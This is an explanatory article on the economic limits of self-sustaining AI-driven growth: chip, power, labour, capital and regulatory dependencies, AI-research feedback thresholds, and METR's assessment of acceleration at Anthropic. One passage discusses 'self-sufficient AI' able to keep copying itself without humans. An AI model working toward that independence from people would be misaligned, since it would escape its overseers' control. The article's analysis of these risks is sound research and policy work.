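# Economic dependencies limiting self-sustaining growth driven by AI systems

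## What it would mean for AI-driven growth to sustain itself

Self-sustaining growth driven by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical process in which AI systems supply so much of what they need to improve and multiply that their growth no longer depends on increasing outside help. No such process exists today, but AI already does some of the work of making better AI. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase.

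AI also earns money, and AI companies spend much of it on chips. More chips let them do larger training runs and deploy more copies of a model, which gives them more to sell. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the leading companies' revenues have grown four- to fivefold a year and their computing power three- to fourfold. The remaining step, which is mostly still a prospect, is for machines under AI control to build power plants, chip factories and more machines, which would in turn allow more AI to run.

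### Feedback and rates of growth

All of these are feedback loops, meaning processes whose output later becomes an input to the same process. Feedback loops are common and often harmless. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips running better chip-design tools. That loop alone is not generally expected to cause runaway progress in chip design. Whether a loop can sustain growth depends on how strong it is and how much it relies on outside inputs.

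An external input is something that a growing system needs but does not produce. Whether an input is external depends on what we count as part of the system. Chips are external to a company that only writes AI software, but not to an economy that makes them. Where we draw the boundary can also change whether growth counts as self-sustaining. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), organisations that share their improvements can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

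A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases over a given time, and a doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems, has been growing at rates that few industries ever see. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the capacity itself grew by more than 200 per cent. An increase of 200 per cent is a tripling, and anything that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months. (Capacity outran spending because chips improved, so a dollar bought more.)

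In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so a quantity takes the same time to double however large it becomes. In accelerating growth, the rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If successive doublings took twelve months, then six, then three and so on, infinitely many of them would fit into two years, which is where talk of a "singularity" comes from. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that such growth is possible only if the time needed to complete each cycle of the feedback loop also shrinks rapidly towards zero, but training runs and building factories take time.

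An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. If a laboratory hires 10 per cent more researchers and makes discoveries 4 per cent faster as a result, the elasticity of discovery to researchers is about 0.4. A feedback loop is a chain of such responses. For example, better methods make better models, which speed up the search for methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the elasticities along the chain to find out whether the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

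### Forethought's three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other methods used to make AI. Much of the gain shows up as algorithmic efficiency, meaning the same capability takes less compute. The loop can run quickly, since training a new leading model takes about three months and refinements after training take much less. But it depends heavily on chips made outside the loop, electricity to run them, and human researchers for whatever part of the research AI cannot yet do.

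The chip technology loop covers the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. AI would design better chips for existing factories, or fabs, to make. The fabs remain an external input, as does a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A fab can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing enough chips to match the stock already in use takes much longer, perhaps twelve months by Davidson and colleagues' rough estimate. They also expect AI to take over this work later than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and the experiments are physical.

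In the chip production loop, robots would mine the materials, build the fabs and operate them. This loop would produce most of what the other two have to obtain from outside the system, leaving mainly natural resources, energy and permission to build. It is also the slowest and the furthest off, because a fab takes years to build and the loop requires robots far more capable than today's. The loop that could start soonest depends most on outside inputs. Better AI might find faster ways to build a fab, but only after the quicker loops had produced that AI.

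Davidson and colleagues reason that progress in a loop speeds up if doubling what goes in more than doubles what comes out. Assuming that AI had fully automated the work, and leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements, and the one for software is especially uncertain. It depends on an estimate that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4, at which progress would slow until it petered out, to 3.6.

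### Continuing, accelerating, and doing without people

Discussions of "recursive self-improvement" often conflate quite different claims. METR, a research group that assesses AI capabilities and risks, found that some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for progress with no human involvement (METR, 2026). It helps to separate three possible meanings of the claim that AI-driven growth sustains itself.

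In the mildest sense, growth sustains itself if it continues when external inputs stop increasing. A fixed group of researchers with a fixed stock of chips will keep discovering things, even if each discovery is harder than the last and the growth rate slowly falls. The growth rate might also hold steady. If robots can do all the work in an economy, doubling the number of robots and factories about doubles output, including the output of new robots, so the economy grows exponentially.

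A stronger claim is that growth speeds up while external inputs stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues study this as self-sustaining acceleration. In the robot economy, it could happen if the robots also invented better robots. The acceleration can still depend on the external inputs. If a company kept the same 500 researchers and the same data centre for three years, and its models improved faster each year, that would count as self-sustaining acceleration, even though the company still relied on its researchers and on other people to run the power station.

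The claim that an AI system needs no people at all is separate from claims about how fast it grows or improves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as AI systems that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need chips, power plants, mines, and robots to maintain all of these. Such a system could expand slowly for centuries. An AI company that still depends on people might stop within days if the power station's staff stayed at home, even if its progress had been accelerating sharply.

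Full automation of a task guarantees none of these. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could be prevented by diminishing returns or by a bottleneck (an input that is hard to replace and whose slow growth holds back the whole process). They are replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion.

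Bottlenecks limit how much automation can speed up research. If a project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and two for running experiments on scarce chips, an AI that writes the code instantly cuts it to two weeks, a fivefold speed-up. An even better programmer would save nothing more, because the experiments still take two weeks. Some tasks also have a ceiling. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress surges and then settles. In their model, the feedback can be strong enough for progress to accelerate even while people still do part of the research.

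AI that is able to do a job may still depend on the people who currently do it. Cotra allows for a world in which AI could run and repair the power stations but humans still do so, out of habit or caution. If those humans vanished, the AI might not be able to build the necessary robots in time.

### Closure, or the trouble with the last 5 per cent

Engineers who study self-replicating machines use the word closure for the degree to which a system produces what it needs to maintain and enlarge itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) examined the problem of closure for a factory on the Moon. A system with high closure may still be far from independent, as a small example shows.

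Suppose a factory consists of 1,000 parts and can make 950 of them, or 95 per cent. To build a copy of itself, it must buy the other 50. The two factories then buy 100 parts to become four, and the four buy 200 to become eight. After five doublings there are 32 factories, which must buy 1,600 parts to double again. Each factory can still make 95 per cent of the parts for a copy, but the supplier has to sell 32 times as many parts as it did for the first doubling.

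If the supplier cannot deliver more than 50 parts a year, the factories can add only one new factory a year, however many already exist, and their growth is no longer exponential. If the supplier grows by 10 per cent a year, the factories' growth will fall towards 10 per cent. Raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent lets the same deliveries support five times as many new factories, so the number of factories can double a little more than two extra times before supply limits growth again.

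The factory could redesign itself to use fewer bought parts, find a second supplier, or offer a price high enough to make the first one expand. How well these options work depends on which parts it has to buy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports studies of space manufacturing that concluded 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. Engineers in the field call the remainder "vitamin parts". Microchips are the main example, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. This is a problem for AI because it runs on microchips, the hardest of these parts to make.

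Freitas and Merkle also describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and made nearly every part of its cars. It is a good example of closure in making cars, but the complex did not build copies of itself, and it needed workers.

### What the loops still take from outside

The most obvious dependency is human labour. People at the AI companies still choose most of the goals and judge which results to trust. The best evidence of how far that is changing comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both published figures on how much their own models contribute to research. Labour outside the laboratory may be harder to replace. Cotra and Lee disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where they consider whether AI could do without people in particular jobs, such as mining and cable repair.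 Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, thinks that for many jobs robots could do 99 per cent of the work, but somebody would still have to be on site for the rest.

Two theoretical studies help show how much the dependencies matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research raises output and output funds more research, a financial link that Forethought's three loops leave out. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that machines do all the work and uses statistics on American industry to estimate that output could then double roughly every year. Removing labour as a constraint makes it easier to see what else limits machines' production of more machines.

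Every loop depends on electricity, because each chip in use draws power, and new power plants and grid connections can take longer to get than the chips. For example, xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, was in a hurry to build its Memphis data centres and had to find power for them just as quickly.

The chips come from a few highly specialised manufacturers, especially TSMC. China is trying to build that industry within its borders, which is about the closest the world has come to an experiment in closure for AI hardware.

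Capital here means money that investors and lenders provide before revenue arrives. AI companies still use capital to pay for most of their spending, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so the loop from earnings to chips is not yet self-financing. The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI show the size of the shortfall and who has been covering it.

Institutional consent is permission from governments, regulators and local communities to build data centres and release models. A company can lobby for this permission but cannot grant it to itself, and institutions can withdraw it later. Binder mentions that in 2026 the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. American decisions are a natural case to study because so many of the leading developers and their data centres are in the United States, where a refusal can stop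 a company from building capacity or selling what that capacity produces.

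## AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Of Forethought's three loops, software has the fewest physical needs, so a speed-up should show first inside companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from public data that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings can be true because Anthropic was still adding chips and staff, and self-sustaining acceleration has to happen without adding more of either.

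### How strong the feedback has to be

In industries from farming to semiconductors, each discovery has tended to make the next one harder, so steady progress has taken more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback from AI outweighs this if

return to research × research response × capability response > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Research effort combines human researchers, AI doing research and the chips that run experiments. The return already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

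The research response is how much research effort rises when the models become more capable. The capability response is how much more capable the models become when methods improve but training compute stays the same.

When the product is greater than 1, a small improvement in methods leads through the loop to a larger one, so progress accelerates. At exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and below 1 its growth rate falls.

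### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, scores have risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. This equals about 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase, the unit used in the formula. They assume that doubling the efficiency of methods raises capability as much as doubling compute, so 6.5 is used as the capability response.

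The return to research is estimated by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold and the stock of chips growing about 3.3-fold. Since the two grew at about the same rate, the return is about 1.

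The remaining quantity, the research response, has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one point on the index requires methods about 15 per cent more efficient, which at a return of 1 require about 15 per cent more research effort. Unless the improved model raises research effort by at least that much, the next point will take longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

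Nobody has measured whether it did. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the April 2026 report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, put their speed-up at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. An average of 15 per cent would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up.

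The calculation is useful, but every number in it is uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth at the leading companies range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. With the same growth in effort but 2.5-fold efficiency growth, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

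The growth of research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1 per cent or less. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. Outsiders cannot tell whether effort is growing that fast, because neither company publishes how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI agents.

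The fourfold speed-up is the least reliable figure. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes only people's work, which is one part of research effort, and the staff were describing Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The true average may therefore be well below 9 per cent.

However, the condition depends on the effect of the next point, while 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest points could therefore be worth 15 per cent.

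### What the speed-up figures measure

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount the company's engineers merged had been steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

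In a July 2026 note, METR suggested some reasons why the amount of code merged may overstate research progress. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same task. It may also speed people up more than 20-fold on code they would not have bothered to write before, which is worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as their normal code. For example, a researcher who builds a useful chart viewer in ten minutes has merged a lot of code, but this may not improve the next model.

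Surveys have a different problem, because people find it hard to judge what they would have achieved without AI. In May 2026 METR published a survey that asked technical workers about the value of their work separately from their speed, and they reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In the same month METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, saying that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

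Controlled trials should be more reliable than surveys, and in 2025 METR ran one that found AI slowed experienced programmers down. In a second trial, the programmers withheld some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and METR concluded in February 2026 that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the speedup. The surveys therefore probably overestimate the speedup and the trials underestimate it, and their estimates are far apart.

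Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which may be harder to automate than code, by comparing its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the human 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

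There is less public evidence about OpenAI. Its compute for coding agents grew 100-fold, and because chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time, the company presumably thinks the agents are worth it. However, this figure measures how much OpenAI uses the agents, not what they achieve.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic with access to unpublished company data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI research at a leading company is speeding up. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

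METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

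When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old trend, but that including internal models makes that reading hard to defend.

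Faster AI progress does not by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capabilities had already begun improving faster around 2024, when companies started releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A good new method can speed up progress whether people or AI systems discover it. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's evidence has the same limitation.

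METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

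Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The redacted material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw that evidence, so its judgement deserves weight, but METR describes the evidence as open to several interpretations.

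The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic would cross it if capabilities advanced twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI was plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

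### Why doubling progress may take ten times the labour

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, the total was two. Doubling it to four with compute growing as before requires three units from methods, so progress in methods has to triple. She allows for a range of two- to threefold.

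Researchers also need experiments to find out which ideas work. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in methods, so a two- to threefold gain requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up would be around tenfold, though she is very uncertain. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from their internal models.

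Tenfold here means each researcher does ten days' work in one. This achieves much more than hiring ten times as many people would, because they would duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

Others use different rates to convert faster labour into faster progress. METR guessed in its July note that a 3.5-fold speed-up of researchers would be enough to double the pace of overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.75 times as fast. He did not believe the fourfold figure, and his best guess for the true one was about 1.55. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's result was well above his prediction.

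Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's mathematical work is a reason for caution about such extrapolations. His *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

### Experiments need chips

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and about 10 per cent to final training runs. If ideas become plentiful but chips remain scarce, ideas will have to wait to be tested.

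How much limited compute slows AI research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A researcher might design a smaller test, predict a result without running it, or catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution in 2025 by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative cost of researchers and chips changed, but their findings were inconclusive. Randomly varying the labour and compute given to research teams would be a more direct test, but it is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest trying it with AI labour or asking managers what they would do with twice the chips.

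The issue bears directly on METR's 80 per cent figure. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company also had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, quadrupling labour alone roughly doubles progress, while quadrupling both labour and research compute quadruples it.

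Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the growth in research compute is counted. METR's finding about training compute does not rebut his argument, which is about the chips used to test ideas. Acceleration that depends on getting more chips is not self-sustaining, although AI may deserve some credit for past acceleration from chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made them more useful. Tadepalli's argument also makes METR's failure to find a bottleneck less reassuring, since a company whose supply of chips is growing fast might not notice how much it depends on them.

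Some of the apparent progress in training methods may also have depended on bigger training runs, because some methods save a larger proportion of the compute in large runs than in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training, had been improving about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models.

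Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the quality of the methods or the compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose compute is 10. Raising the quality of methods from 5 to 10 takes capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. In this case, AI could make major discoveries that the company can't use with the chips it has.

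The real limit is probably less severe than that. Companies have been expanding their training runs for years, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that get more out of a small run. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers (human or AI) would look for different methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, because no leading company has had to work with a fixed stock of chips.

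### More copies or better ones

There is evidence that the research benefit of running more copies of a model runs out quickly. METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found their first gains much more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' result comes from a single run on a narrow problem, but it fits a common observation that AI finds the easy improvements very fast and then struggles with harder ones.

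*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this distinction into a model. Many earlier models of AI research treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Taken literally, this means enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

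Neither efficiency gains nor capability gains help for long without the other. If only efficiency rises, the company can run more AI researchers, but they all have to wait for humans to finish the tasks AI cannot do. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how far one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If only capability rises, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so each task gets less computing power.

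Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns on efficiency and capability are both above 1. The return on efficiency is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tasks that only humans can do put a ceiling on research, and the return on capability is the number of times that ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The human share of tasks doesn't have to reach zero, as long as it shrinks fast enough.

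Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model has an even chance of completing. These horizons have been doubling every four to seven months. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases.

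Tadepalli more or less acknowledges that his 49 per cent estimate gives little indication either way. His more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. When he sorted the draws by the speed of efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth produced self-sustaining acceleration, against 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depends on the same poorly measured quantity. Tadepalli's model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, and adding them would presumably lower the 49 per cent.

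### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author known for his early forecasts of cheap solar power, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concludes that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but he thinks that real research is harder than the benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

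The gap between Naam and Cunningham and colleagues is large, since 9 per cent is more than half of 15. Much of it could depend on which estimate of the speed-up one accepts. If AI had made Anthropic's staff 1.55 times as fast, as Greenblatt guessed, the gain over 16 points would be less than 3 per cent a point and the loop would be five to six times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. That no longer holds for Anthropic, given what METR found in the unreleased models. The speed-up that staff report has also risen, from fourfold in the spring to about twelvefold in the autumn. Cotra counts labour as half of research effort, and on that basis a twelvefold speed-up would multiply effort by about 3.5. Over 16 points, that is 8 per cent a point, or less if the internal models have gained more than 16. So even the staff's own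 estimate leaves the average response at about half of the threshold, a smaller shortfall than Naam's.

The most recent gains might support a different conclusion. By the same calculation, an increase in the speed-up from fourfold to twelvefold would raise total effort by about 70 per cent. That would meet the condition if the newer models are less than about four points better than Mythos Preview. But both speed-ups are self-reported, and comparing an informal report with a survey is unreliable.

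Cotra and Naam both think that ideas are getting harder to find and that AI has to keep improving just to maintain the pace of progress. They disagree about whether AI is improving fast enough to increase that pace, which depends on numbers that the companies have but the public mostly doesn't. Naam says he could well be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they allocate their compute, and how well people oversee the AI agents. The compute figures would help fill in the spending shares missing from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. The three measures do not include growth in algorithmic efficiency, the number Tadepalli most wants.

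## A growth model in which AI research and the economy feed each other

The calculation for Anthropic treated chips as an external input, but the company buys them partly with revenue from its models. If we model the whole economy, economic growth can supply much of what the software loop takes from outside.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model research in several sectors and the economic output that pays for it. They use "explosive growth" to mean accelerating growth, while many other writers use it to mean growth above 30 per cent a year. These definitions differ because an economy could in principle grow by 40 per cent every year without accelerating.

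### Why growth has depended on population

The model builds on a theory that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, published in 1995. Technology improves because people have ideas, and ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues write the theory as

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the amount by which it improves in a year, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.

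Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom keeps rising, so growth slows towards zero. The growth rate holds steady only if the number of researchers keeps increasing:

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth in the number of researchers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put λ/β at about 0.32 for US productivity. The figure comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. That doubling requires research effort to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year, which, multiplied by 0.32, gives productivity growth of just under 1.8 per cent. Jones (2025) calls this need for ever more research the Red Queen theory, because we have to run faster and faster to stay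 in the same place.

A country can increase its number of researchers for a while by moving a larger share of its workers into research. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population, which in the theory grows independently of the economy.

For much of history, growth more or less did accelerate, because better farming fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth in world output stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed in those countries. They also note that the fastest long-term growth on record, around 3 per cent a year, is about as fast as populations grow. The pattern fits the theory well, though the data for distant centuries are poor and some economists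 think institutions matter more.

### Researchers that an economy can build

If AI systems could do a researcher's work, the number of researchers would depend on how many computers the economy builds, and a richer economy can build more. In the past, new ideas let the economy support more people, who then produced more ideas. That feedback loop would return, with new computers rather than population growth adding the researchers.

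Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how strong this loop would have to be for growth to accelerate in a simple economy where machines, including AI workers, do all the work. Growth accelerates if the contribution from better technology, which is 0.32, and the elasticity of output to machines add up to more than 1, so the elasticity has to be above 0.68. At 0.68, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 60 per cent. Growth theorists usually assume something close to 100 per cent, because a second set of identical factories should produce as much as the first unless land or some other fixed input runs short.

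Fast growth might not require new ideas. In another calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let the economy build more AI workers. If an AI as good as the average American worker cost $15,000, output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year once people invested about a fifth of their income. The $15,000 figure depends on a guess about how much computing a human brain does. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

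Davidson and colleagues include both kinds of automation and connect them through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and for the chips and other capital that research uses.

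### When the loops are strong enough

The model needs a way to tell whether the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Let X_i be the level of technology in sector i, and Ẋ_i the amount by which it improves in a year. Then define

M_ij = the percentage by which Ẋ_i rises when X_j is 1 per cent higher.

These numbers form a square table, the feedback matrix M, with one row and one column for each sector. Growth accelerates without outside help when

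ρ(M) > 1,

where ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales up a combination of quantities whose proportions it leaves unchanged, and the dominant eigenvalue is the largest of these factors. Here it measures how strongly the sectors amplify progress when they advance together. The threshold is 1 because, once technology is 1 per cent better, the yearly improvement must also be 1 per cent larger just to keep the growth rate where it was.

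Suppose the economy has two research sectors, software and chips. With invented numbers, a 1 per cent improvement in either sector raises further progress in that sector by 0.6 per cent, so each would slow down alone. It also raises progress in the other sector by 0.5 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and because it exceeds 1, the two sectors accelerate together, although neither would alone.

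Now suppose the effect of better software on chips falls from 0.5 to 0.2. When two sectors have the same effect on themselves, the dominant eigenvalue is that effect plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects, which here is 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.92. Software growth would still speed up at first, but chip growth would slow down, so chips would contribute less and less to software's progress. Software would end up growing about one and a half times as fast as chips. At that point, when chips improve by 1 per cent and software by 1.5 per cent, yearly progress rises by only 0.9 per cent in chips and 1.4 per cent in software, so both growth rates fall.

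The cross-effects multiply each other, so they raise the eigenvalue only if software and chips each improve the other. If better software did nothing for chips, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.6 no matter how much software gained from better chips.

Automation makes these effects larger. A better chip may give human researchers a better tool, but when AI does the research, the same chip also lets the economy run more researchers.

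### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of the model, calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI had fully automated software research and that automation in the other sectors had reached 5 per cent. In the simulation, growth reached a singularity within six years.

No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

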